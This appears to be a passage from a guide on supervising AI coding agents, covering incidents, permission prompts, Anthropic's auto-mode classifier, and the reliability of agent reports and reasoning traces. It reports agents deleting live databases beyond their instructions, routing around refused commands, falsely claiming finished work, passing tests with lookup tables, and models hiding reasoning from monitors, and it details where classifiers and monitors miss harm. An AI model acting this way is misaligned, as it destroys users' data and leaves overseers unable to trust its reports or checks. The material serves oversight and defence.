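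Both sites then depended on the same set-up in Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a record of what it has built. Grigorev had left that record on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record across, and the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then proposed using Terraform's destroy command, which removes everything on record, as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the agent go ahead. The command erased the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

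The automatic backups vanished too, but AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. The trouble started with a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blames for the disaster. But if Grigorev had taken the agent's advice, the destroy command would probably have removed only the small website.

He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. This is about as strict as limits get, and it gives up much of the agent's convenience. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data, so a team that does this knows it can undo a deletion.

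Changes to a test copy can also affect the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that cleaned out a test copy containing 614 folders that were pointers to a developer's working files. The clean-up followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files. The story rests on one Reddit post that is no longer online. Before relying on a test system, an engineer can easily check for this danger by changing a harmless record there and seeing whether the live one changes too.

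### Write standing instructions, and enforce the ones that matter

Standing instructions tell the agent what an experienced colleague would know about the code. The shop's file might include these lines:

```
Store all amounts of money in whole cents.
Run the billing tests after any change to the billing folder.
Ask before adding a library.
Never connect to the live database.
```

One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study called such a file "the most important asset" and said that instructions directly affect the quality of the agent's output. This is one person's judgement rather than a measurement. Still, writing a rule down once takes less work than repeating it in every request, as long as someone updates the file when the code changes.

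The first three lines can remain written instructions, because the damage is usually small if the agent ignores one. The fourth needs more than a written instruction. Lemkin's eleven warnings did not stop the Replit agent, and PocketOS's written safety rules did not stop Cursor. Crane concludes that the systems the agent acts on have to enforce the limits. For the shop, this means withholding the live database password from the agent as well as writing the rule.

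A deny list enforces limits only partly. The software that runs the agent's commands compares each one with a list of forbidden actions and blocks any match. One interviewed developer used a deny list to protect things the agent should never delete. But there is often another way to do the same damage. Blocking the usual command for deleting files would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent sent its deletion request over the internet with a general-purpose tool.

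An allow list names the commands that the agent may run and blocks everything else. It protects against dangers that nobody foresaw, but it causes more interruptions. Those are worth accepting for work near live data, but would mostly be a nuisance when the agent is renaming functions.

Many engineers never choose a mode for their agent. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had seen videos about configuring agents but "just" used the default mode. Several participants felt they had little control over how their agents worked. The researchers attribute this partly to participants relying mostly on prompts and not writing standing instructions.

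The developer whose agent came from another team had even less information. A central team may well configure an agent better than each engineer would, but the engineer still needs to know what the agent can read, change and delete, and where the data goes. Whoever sets up the agent should write this down and give it to everyone who uses the agent.

### Split the task

Developers in the same study split work into pieces that had few side effects and that they could test separately. Smaller pieces changed fewer files, so they were easier to review and correct. They also left the agent fewer decisions to make without knowing the rest of the application. One developer learned this after handing over too much. The agent decided an important technical question one way in one part of a project and another way hours later, and the result was "a hodgepodge".

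The engineer can split the refund feature into three pieces that match the sorting. The agent can write the refund function as one piece and create the refunds table in the test database as another. A person does the third, adding the table to the live database. If the engineer hands over all three as one task, the agent needs live access throughout, although only the last step uses it.

Every piece needs its own instructions and review, so very small pieces can take longer than doing the work by hand. Splitting can also hide faults that arise between pieces, so the pieces need to be tested together too. For example, the refund function and the support staff's screen may each work as intended while neither prevents a second refund.

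### Agree a plan, and the tests that would show it done

Misunderstandings are easiest to correct in a written plan. The interviewed developers used plans to settle how data would flow, what the main components were and how they connected. They questioned the agent's proposals, asking for example why it proposed two classes (units of code) when one might do. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the few crucial lines of code himself and gave them to the agent. A second developer had one agent research the issue and answer questions, then had another turn the results into a prompt for the coding agent.

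Many agents have a planning mode, in which they can read files and propose changes but are not supposed to make any. Lemkin had no such mode, so he could not discuss ideas during the freeze without risking the live app. Planning modes can fail, though. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files despite an order to run nothing, and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a "critical bug" in Cursor's planning mode. For sensitive code, it is safer to combine planning mode with read-only access.

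The developers said the hardest part is choosing how much detail to give. One described a journey planner that has to go from X to Y with a stop at T. Given only that outline, the agent writes a fixed route through T, but the program needed a setting for how long to stop. Others over-explained, for instance by specifying a programming language that was obvious from the project. Developers did not always know in advance how much help the agent needed, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved.

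Their experience suggests that standard problems with well-known solutions need little explanation, while unusual conditions that depend on the company's own records need a lot. A developer who has seen what a particular agent tends to get wrong can add detail on those points. It also helps to consider what the agent could find by reading the repository, which would show the language the project uses but not that support staff sometimes handle the same complaint twice.

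The plan should also say how everyone will know that the work is done. For refunds, the engineer could write down these tests before the agent starts:

| Situation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Customer paid 100; staff refund 40 | Balance rises by 40 |
| Customer paid 100; staff refund 120 | The shop refuses |
| Customer paid 100; staff refund 60, then another 60 | The shop refuses the second refund |
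| Two people each refund 60 of the same 100 at the same moment | Only one refund goes through |

The third test would catch the fault from the first section, which the agent's own tests missed. The engineer still has to think of a second refund, but that is probably easier when asking what support staff might do than when reading finished code. A manager or a member of the support team can also suggest such cases, since this requires no programming. If the engineer sets the expected results first, the agent can write the test code without also deciding what counts as correct. Someone must then check that the agent has not changed those results to make the tests pass.

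A one-sentence plan and the existing tests are enough for renaming a private function, but deleting live records needs a plan that identifies exactly which records to delete. The agent can first write a query that only counts them. If the engineer expects about 300 and the query returns 41,000, they have found the mistake before anything is deleted.

An approved plan gives the engineer something to compare the agent's actions with during the run, but whether the agent followed it still has to be checked in review. Grigorev had agreed to let the agent remove some duplicates, but the destroy command was a different task that affected much more. If the agent mentions a new method halfway through, the engineer should stop it and classify the task again.

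## Approving the agent's actions while it runs

To stop an agent that departs from the plan, an engineer needs some way to block an action before the agent takes it. Coding agents offer several arrangements for this, from a permission prompt for every action to no checks at all:

| Arrangement | What it costs | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | Constant interruptions | Anything the person approves without seeing the danger |
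| A list of pre-approved actions | Some upkeep | Harm done with a command on the list |
| A sandbox (an isolated environment) | Set-up for each new tool or connection | Damage inside the sandbox, and faulty code that someone later merges |
| A classifier (software that decides for the user) | A short delay, and some harmless actions blocked | Dangers that it misjudges or never sees |
| No checks | No time at all | Everything that the agent's access allows |

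### Prompts, lists and sandboxes

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and command. For the refund feature, this could mean dozens of prompts to edit the billing file, run its tests and edit it again. The agent waits for each answer, so the engineer can't start a long task and walk away. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

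A list of pre-approved actions is an allow list, except that the agent can ask to take actions that aren't on it. The list is safer when its entries are narrow. An entry for running the billing tests lets the agent do little without asking. But an engineer who is tired of approving Python commands may approve all of them at once, and a Python program can delete a database as easily as it can run a test. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered a whole programming language.

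A sandbox limits what any command can reach. In Claude Code's version, commands have restricted access to files and the network, and the agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). However, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The agent can also do harm inside the sandbox, for instance by deleting a day's unsaved work.

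A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with no checks, although Anthropic advises against this outside isolated environments. Running without checks may be reasonable in a disposable sandbox with fake records, but it is much riskier on a machine where the agent could find a password for live data, as one did at PocketOS.

### A classifier that decides for the user

Anthropic's classifier is part of auto mode, a setting the company released in March 2026 and made the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable automatic reviewer.

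In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including most commands, go to a separate AI model, which assesses whether the action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The separate model should never approve a few kinds of action, such as sending passwords outside the company.

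Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March. Among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

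In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. People can make this mistake too, as Grigorev did when he let the agent run the destroy command.

A false alarm usually does little harm because the agent tries something else. But *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), an evaluation of such classifiers, warns that users frustrated by frequent false alarms may turn the protection off or grant broader permissions. At a rate of 0.4%, a run of 500 harmless actions would produce two false alarms, which most people would probably tolerate.

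Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement over having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its case for making auto mode the default therefore depends on how carefully people approve actions in practice.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's figures from March 2026 and 97% in its figures from August. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

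That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it. If nearly all requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. Engineers also refuse some harmless requests, perhaps because they would rather do the step another way. Two very different reviewers could then have the same approval rate:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
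|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | 21 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because an engineer can reject a plan over any one decision in it. If a plan contained 16 decisions, and each had a 3% chance of being unwanted, the same as a single command, the engineer would reject 39% of plans while paying no more attention to them than to commands. The plan figure does show that users are willing to reject what an agent proposes.

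People's own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably too low because it is self-reported.

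### What people catch when someone plants a dangerous request

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous requests by planting them in the sessions of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

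The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so 110 commands got past both. If every tester had also reviewed the commands auto mode allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts because there are so many. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly were probably more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

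Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. The 0.4% from March makes it unlikely that auto mode did this, but that figure came from other actions and an earlier version of the classifier. The testers also had less at stake than engineers working on their own systems, and some may have assumed that a dangerous command in a test environment could do no harm. The 13.6% is therefore probably lower than what engineers catch in their own code, though nobody has measured the difference.

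People caught far more in two independent experiments, neither of which involved coding. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe. People who saw an ordinary prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw a fuller prompt, with the user's original restriction and the consequence of the action, refused 76%. The people with the fuller prompt took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and approved 86% of the legitimate requests, compared with 92%.

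In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

| Experiment | Bad requests | Share caught with an ordinary prompt |
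|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more harmless prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The catch rate was lowest where dangerous requests were rarest and people had other work to do. This fits the earlier findings on rare targets and divided attention, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that these factors caused the low rate. Everyday work with a coding agent is more like Anthropic's set-up in both respects.

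In another group in Yan's experiment, an AI classifier approved eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked those seven only 53.9% of the time.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was running. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of all excessive actions, so standing rules protect people only if they are willing to choose "never".

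### Two dangerous commands in one session

Small differences in catch rate matter more when an agent makes several dangerous requests. Suppose it makes two in a session, and catching one has no effect on the chance of catching the other. If the catch rate is *c*, the chance of catching both is *c* × *c*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − c²

If a checker catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the chance that at least one of two gets past it is about 98%, assuming it catches or misses each one independently. If it catches 89%, the chance is about 21% for two commands and 69% for ten.

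Catches are unlikely to be fully independent, because a classifier that misses one deletion will probably miss a similar one. At a catch rate of 89%, the chance that at least one of the two gets through would be 21% if catches were independent and 11% if the classifier always caught both or neither. The true figure would lie between them. Even 11% is too high for an action that could wipe out a company's records, so a good classifier doesn't replace limits on the agent's access.

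### Outside tests of auto mode

In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead an agent to do harm. The agent did harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. In another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The agent did harm in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval step. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

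These modest gains don't directly contradict the 89%. The researchers used another company's model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design rather than Anthropic's product. Their runs without approval also used a simpler agent program than Claude Code. They were also comparing auto mode with their own system, Caper.

Their explanation for the hidden harms is still convincing. The command `make clean` usually deletes only temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it deletes, and in another project that might be the source code and its entire history. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart, and neither can an engineer who sees only the command in a prompt.

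Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy and shows a separate AI model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this check and kept the same AI models, harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to cut the copy off from the network.

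Auto mode also handles vague requests poorly. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which auto mode missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions, and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. According to Wu and colleagues, a stress test of this kind used requests that didn't make clear what the agent should act on or how much it should do. If an engineer specifies which branches to delete, the classifier can compare the command with the request.

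Anthropic also reports data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even with no checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

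Auto mode is probably safer than no checks or a person who approves by habit, but the evidence doesn't show that it's better than an engineer who carefully reads a few important requests.

### How supervision changes with experience

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Auto mode did not exist yet, so these users were letting the agent act without a classifier to check it. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

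Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less, letting routine steps go ahead and intervening when something needs correcting. Its model sorted a sample of interruptions by reason, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of the added trust may also be deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

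The same figures are compatible with complacency. People who approve each action in advance have less need to interrupt, so switching to auto-approve would raise the number of interruptions even if they paid less attention overall. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

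Confirming either reading requires knowing how many harmful actions each group failed to stop. Either way, interrupting works only if the engineer has time to do it. At PocketOS, someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it.

### Choosing which actions should still reach a person

The earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost also applies to approval prompts. At $90 an hour, the 16 seconds that people spent on an ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would cost about 40 cents. If one test run in 1,000 does $20 of damage, even a perfect reviewer would save only two cents per prompt. But if one change in 100 to the live database does $50,000 of damage, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the damaging changes would still save an average of $68 per prompt.

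The 40-cent figure excludes the engineer's lost concentration and any effect on later prompts. If people refuse less often as prompts accumulate, each needless prompt makes them slightly less likely to read the important ones properly. Removing routine prompts may therefore improve safety as well as save time.

For the online shop, the actions could be divided up like this:

| Action | Who or what decides | Reason |
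|---|---|---|
| Reading code, editing project files, running the billing tests | Nobody during the run | The team can restore the files, and a reviewer will see the edits in the diff |
| Installing a library, running an unfamiliar script | The classifier, with the command running in a sandbox | The command may do more than its name suggests, but the damage stays contained |
| Changing the live database, deleting customer records, issuing real refunds | A person | Customers could suffer harm that is difficult or impossible to undo |
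| Sending passwords or customer data outside the company | Nobody; the system blocks it | The refund task never requires it |

Practitioners already make similar distinctions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator access. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

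A fixed list won't cover everything, because a familiar action can be wrong for the current task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed other projects too. Any action that the agreed plan doesn't explain is therefore a good reason to ask, even if the agent has permission to take it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one practitioner's rule that an agent may perform a type of action alone once people approve about 95% of such requests without changes, except that irreversible or far-reaching actions always need human approval. The exception is sensible, but nobody has tested the 95% threshold. Claude Code's approval prompts as a whole would meet it, whether or not users read them. It would be safer to check a sample of past actions and count how many caused trouble.

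When people refuse a request, they should also tell the agent what outcome they want to prevent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests, after which it stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had meant to set. If an engineer refuses a command that deletes old payment records, the agent may look for another command that does the same thing. An instruction such as "Do not delete any payment records" covers both commands.

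## What an overseer needs to see

To learn whether an agent has respected a refusal, an engineer has to see what it did next. The agent's own account is the easiest thing to read, but it may be wrong, and the record that would correct it may be in a log the engineer has never opened. Different decisions call for different evidence. For the refund feature, the main ones are:

| Decision | What the person must be able to see | What can happen otherwise |
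|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | The exact command, the system it will reach, what it will change, and any limit the user has set | The engineer approves a "clean-up" that deletes live payments |
| Accept a plan | The code and data it will touch, the agent's assumptions, and the tests that will show the work is done | Nobody notices that the plan assumes one refund per payment |
| Merge a change | The diff, the full check results for this exact version, and any step outside the plan | The reviewer relies on checks that passed on an earlier version |
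| Release it | The version about to go live, how it behaves in a test copy, and a proven way to undo it | The shop overpays customers until someone works out how to go back |
| Investigate a failure | Every command with its time and output, the agent's permissions, and the state of the code and data before and after | The team has only the agent's explanation |

An investigation differs from the other four because it depends on records that somebody arranged to keep before anything went wrong.

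### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the agent reports that staff can no longer refund more than a customer paid. The engineer can open a test copy of the shop and try to issue two refunds of 60 on a payment of 100. The engineer then sees the result directly, without relying on the agent's description of its work. But this checks only what the engineer thinks to try, and one person clicking can't easily issue two refunds at the same moment.

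Tools also write records as events happen, such as the repository's history, the output of a test program and the database's list of refunds. These are good evidence of what happened because the agent doesn't compose them. However, a tool records only what it measures, so a passing test is evidence only about the cases it covers. An agent with enough access could shorten or change a record, so the original belongs somewhere the agent can't edit it.

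The agent's summary and its reasoning trace are weaker evidence because a model generates both, and either can differ from what happened. An engineer can check a summary against the tools' records, but a trace is harder to check because no tool records why a model preferred one approach to another. It is uncertain which of the two deserves more trust, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. Both can help an engineer decide where to look, but the decision to accept the work should rest on observation and tool records.

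### Why an agent's summary can mislead

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. An AI model extracted the episodes, and two people who checked 200 of them judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of 16,118 episodes (about 3,600), an agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

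That figure is a share of complaints, and developers can't complain about a false report they believed. To estimate how common such reports are, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with the logs. At least one claim was unfaithful in 37.24% of the reports. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it was false or went further than the evidence, so some of these claims may have happened to be true. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the rate may differ in private company work.

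Most of the work in such sessions seems to be sound. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which describes the dataset that Yang and colleagues sampled, an AI model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of 50 or more. Because the code is usually good, developers may learn to trust the agents' reports, which are less reliable than the code.

Many misleading reports described real work. These are four of the cases that Yang and colleagues traced:

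| What the agent reported | What had happened | What would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| The live system was "deployed and healthy" | The health check had passed for an older version, and the fix was not yet running | The version number on the health check |
| "Done", after 225 tests had passed | The agent had sent the change to the wrong copy of the repository | The pull request itself |
| "All clean" | The agent had cut a code checker's output to a line showing only that the checker had run | The full output |
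| A plugin should start normally | The plugin had started with a stand-in for the real program, and it hung when the user tried it | Starting it in the real program |

Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user's challenge, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Others misdescribed a result, credited work to the wrong place or version, or presented a guess about a cause as fact. In the random sample, 100 of the 162 reports with a bad claim contained more than one, so a reviewer who finds one should check the rest of the report.

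Tang and colleagues found that misreporting by agents made up a growing share of developers' complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints overall became less frequent. The growth was not statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions alone, so it may partly reflect a move to command-line agents. They suggest, but did not test, that training may reward working code and confident completion more than honest reporting because honesty is harder to measure.

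Models differ in how often they report unfinished work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which had agents keep building on their own code, Claude Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of the steps it failed and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%. No other model exceeded 37%. Even Claude Opus 5.5 named no gaps in 32% of its failed steps, so a report that mentions no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

An agent's account of a failure is just another summary. The Replit agent's account was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data. According to Crane's title, the agent at PocketOS "confessed in writing", but a confession generated on request can't replace the list of commands the agent ran. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models fail to acknowledge reasoning that influenced their answers, so an agent asked why it acted may give the wrong reason.

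### What a reasoning trace can show

A trace can sometimes reveal a problem that is hard to see in the diff. If the model writes that it will leave out the check for a second refund to save time, a reader knows where to look. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that AI companies invest in reading traces for signs of intended misbehaviour. It also warned that reading traces would miss some misbehaviour and might become harder with future models.

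Traces often mislead by leaving things out. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are old, and the test may be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

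A coding model's trace can also leave out a shortcut the model took. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model trained on programming tasks with tests that it could see. The model often passed the tests by storing the expected answers in a lookup table. A refund function built this way would return the right balance for the amounts in the tests and fail on others. After ordinary training, the trace often contained only generic remarks about debugging. After training designed to make traces more faithful, the trace revealed the shortcut more often, but the model did not necessarily stop taking it. The experiment didn't measure how often commercial agents do this.

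Traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The trace of a difficult database repair may therefore deserve more trust than the trace of a simple edit. But the paper also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and an engineer reading the trace can't easily tell when that has happened.

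Traces may be becoming less useful for overseeing newer models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their traces as reassuring. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its trace better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

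Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, a technical report on its testing, as showing a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests too. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. So there may be less misbehaviour to find, but what remains is harder to detect by reading the trace.

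OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they scale, although it calls its measures imperfect. The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A worrying sentence in a trace gives an engineer good reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't justify skipping the diff. Relying on traces as the main record of an incident is also risky. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) questions how far investigators can treat traces as records of a model's reasoning, since a correct answer can come with an invalid trace.

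### When software is the only witness

Some important facts about a system are invisible to people who only use it. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe an operator without formal software training who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and, where possible, checked her account against six months of project records.

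Because she couldn't realistically review all the code, she tried new features in a private test copy, had separate agents review each change, and decided herself what to release. Trying features herself worked well for pages and workflows. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automatic repair, which she knew about only from software-generated reports.

Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if only 15 of 20 scheduled checks ran and all 15 passed, it would show 100%. The most serious incident began when a monitor flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure. Its repeated attempts at automatic repair disrupted the platform.

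Adding reviewing agents gave the operator more to judge, because she had to know what each one had looked at and what conclusions its verdict could support. The reviewers also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she tested checks by recreating a failure and confirming that the check caught it.

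Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents, which someone responsible for the shop's backups could turn into questions:

- Does the check restore a backup, or only confirm that a file exists?
- What shows that it ran last night?
- Does the report list checks that returned nothing?
- Can the check start a repair by itself if it is wrong?

Grigorev's nightly restore is a good answer to the first question because a person can see whether the backup can be restored, rather than rely on a claim that it can.

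The researchers also compared the operator's checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that they included 69 of 84 items. This shows that the checks covered many of the right subjects, but not that each check worked. The study had one operator, one platform and no comparison group, so it can't show whether her methods reduced faults. An experienced engineer might have noticed some of the failures sooner, but would still have had to restore a backup to know that it worked.

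### Who can read the records, and for how long

Records are useful only to reviewers who can open them. The engineer running the refund task needs the full log of that run. The second reviewer needs the commands and check results as well as the diff, because a diff doesn't show the steps the agent took. An investigator needs all of this and the live system's logs. Even then, the cause may remain unclear. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the misreporting episodes from the conversation log, and they recommend also saving snapshots of the project's state.

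Logs can contain sensitive data, such as a password from a settings file the agent opened or an address from a customer record it printed. Tang and colleagues removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and access keys from the episodes they extracted, even though developers had deliberately made those logs public. A company's private logs are likely to contain more of this data.

An agent could also find passwords in a log, much as the agent at PocketOS found its token. It is safest to remove passwords before saving the log and to replace any that get through. Removing customer details takes more care, because if a program replaces every name with the same blank, an investigator can't see that two refunds went to the same person. Giving each customer a consistent code hides the name but preserves the connection. The healthcare operator avoided much of the problem by keeping production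 data out of the agents' reach.

People outside the company may also have access to the traces. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra in which the model uses tools, so a team should ask its provider what data it stores and who can read it. The provider may also restrict access to full traces. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. A plan for investigating failures should not assume that the full trace will be available.

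How long to keep a log depends on how long faults take to surface. If the shop reconciles its accounts every three months, a log kept for only 30 days may be gone before anyone notices a double refund. Keeping everything for years exposes more customer data, so the shop might keep commands, approvals, version numbers and check results for a year and delete bulky outputs sooner.

A manager rarely needs the diff or customers' details, but does need information that no single engineer has, such as which agents can reach the live database, how many billing changes skipped their second review, and which checks were due but did not run. These records don't show how good the reviews were, so that has to be measured separately. A manager can test the team's record-keeping by asking for every command from one agent run last month. If nobody can produce them, the team isn't ready to investigate a failure.

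### Choosing what to show first

Giving people all of this at once could make oversight worse. Reviewers already have a lot to read. Wang and colleagues found that agents' successful changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions in a standard test. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research showing that oversight aids trade off understanding against workload, and that people can misread explanations.

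A British simulation gives some support to this objection, though the overseer was an AI model. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the logs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule, according to Exame. When it also received the full reasoning trace, it missed 51%. OpenAI's report on the test doesn't explain why it missed more with the trace or give the number of logs. The trace may have made the evidence harder to find or contained a plausible excuse. In other experiments, traces helped monitors find problems they missed when they saw only actions.

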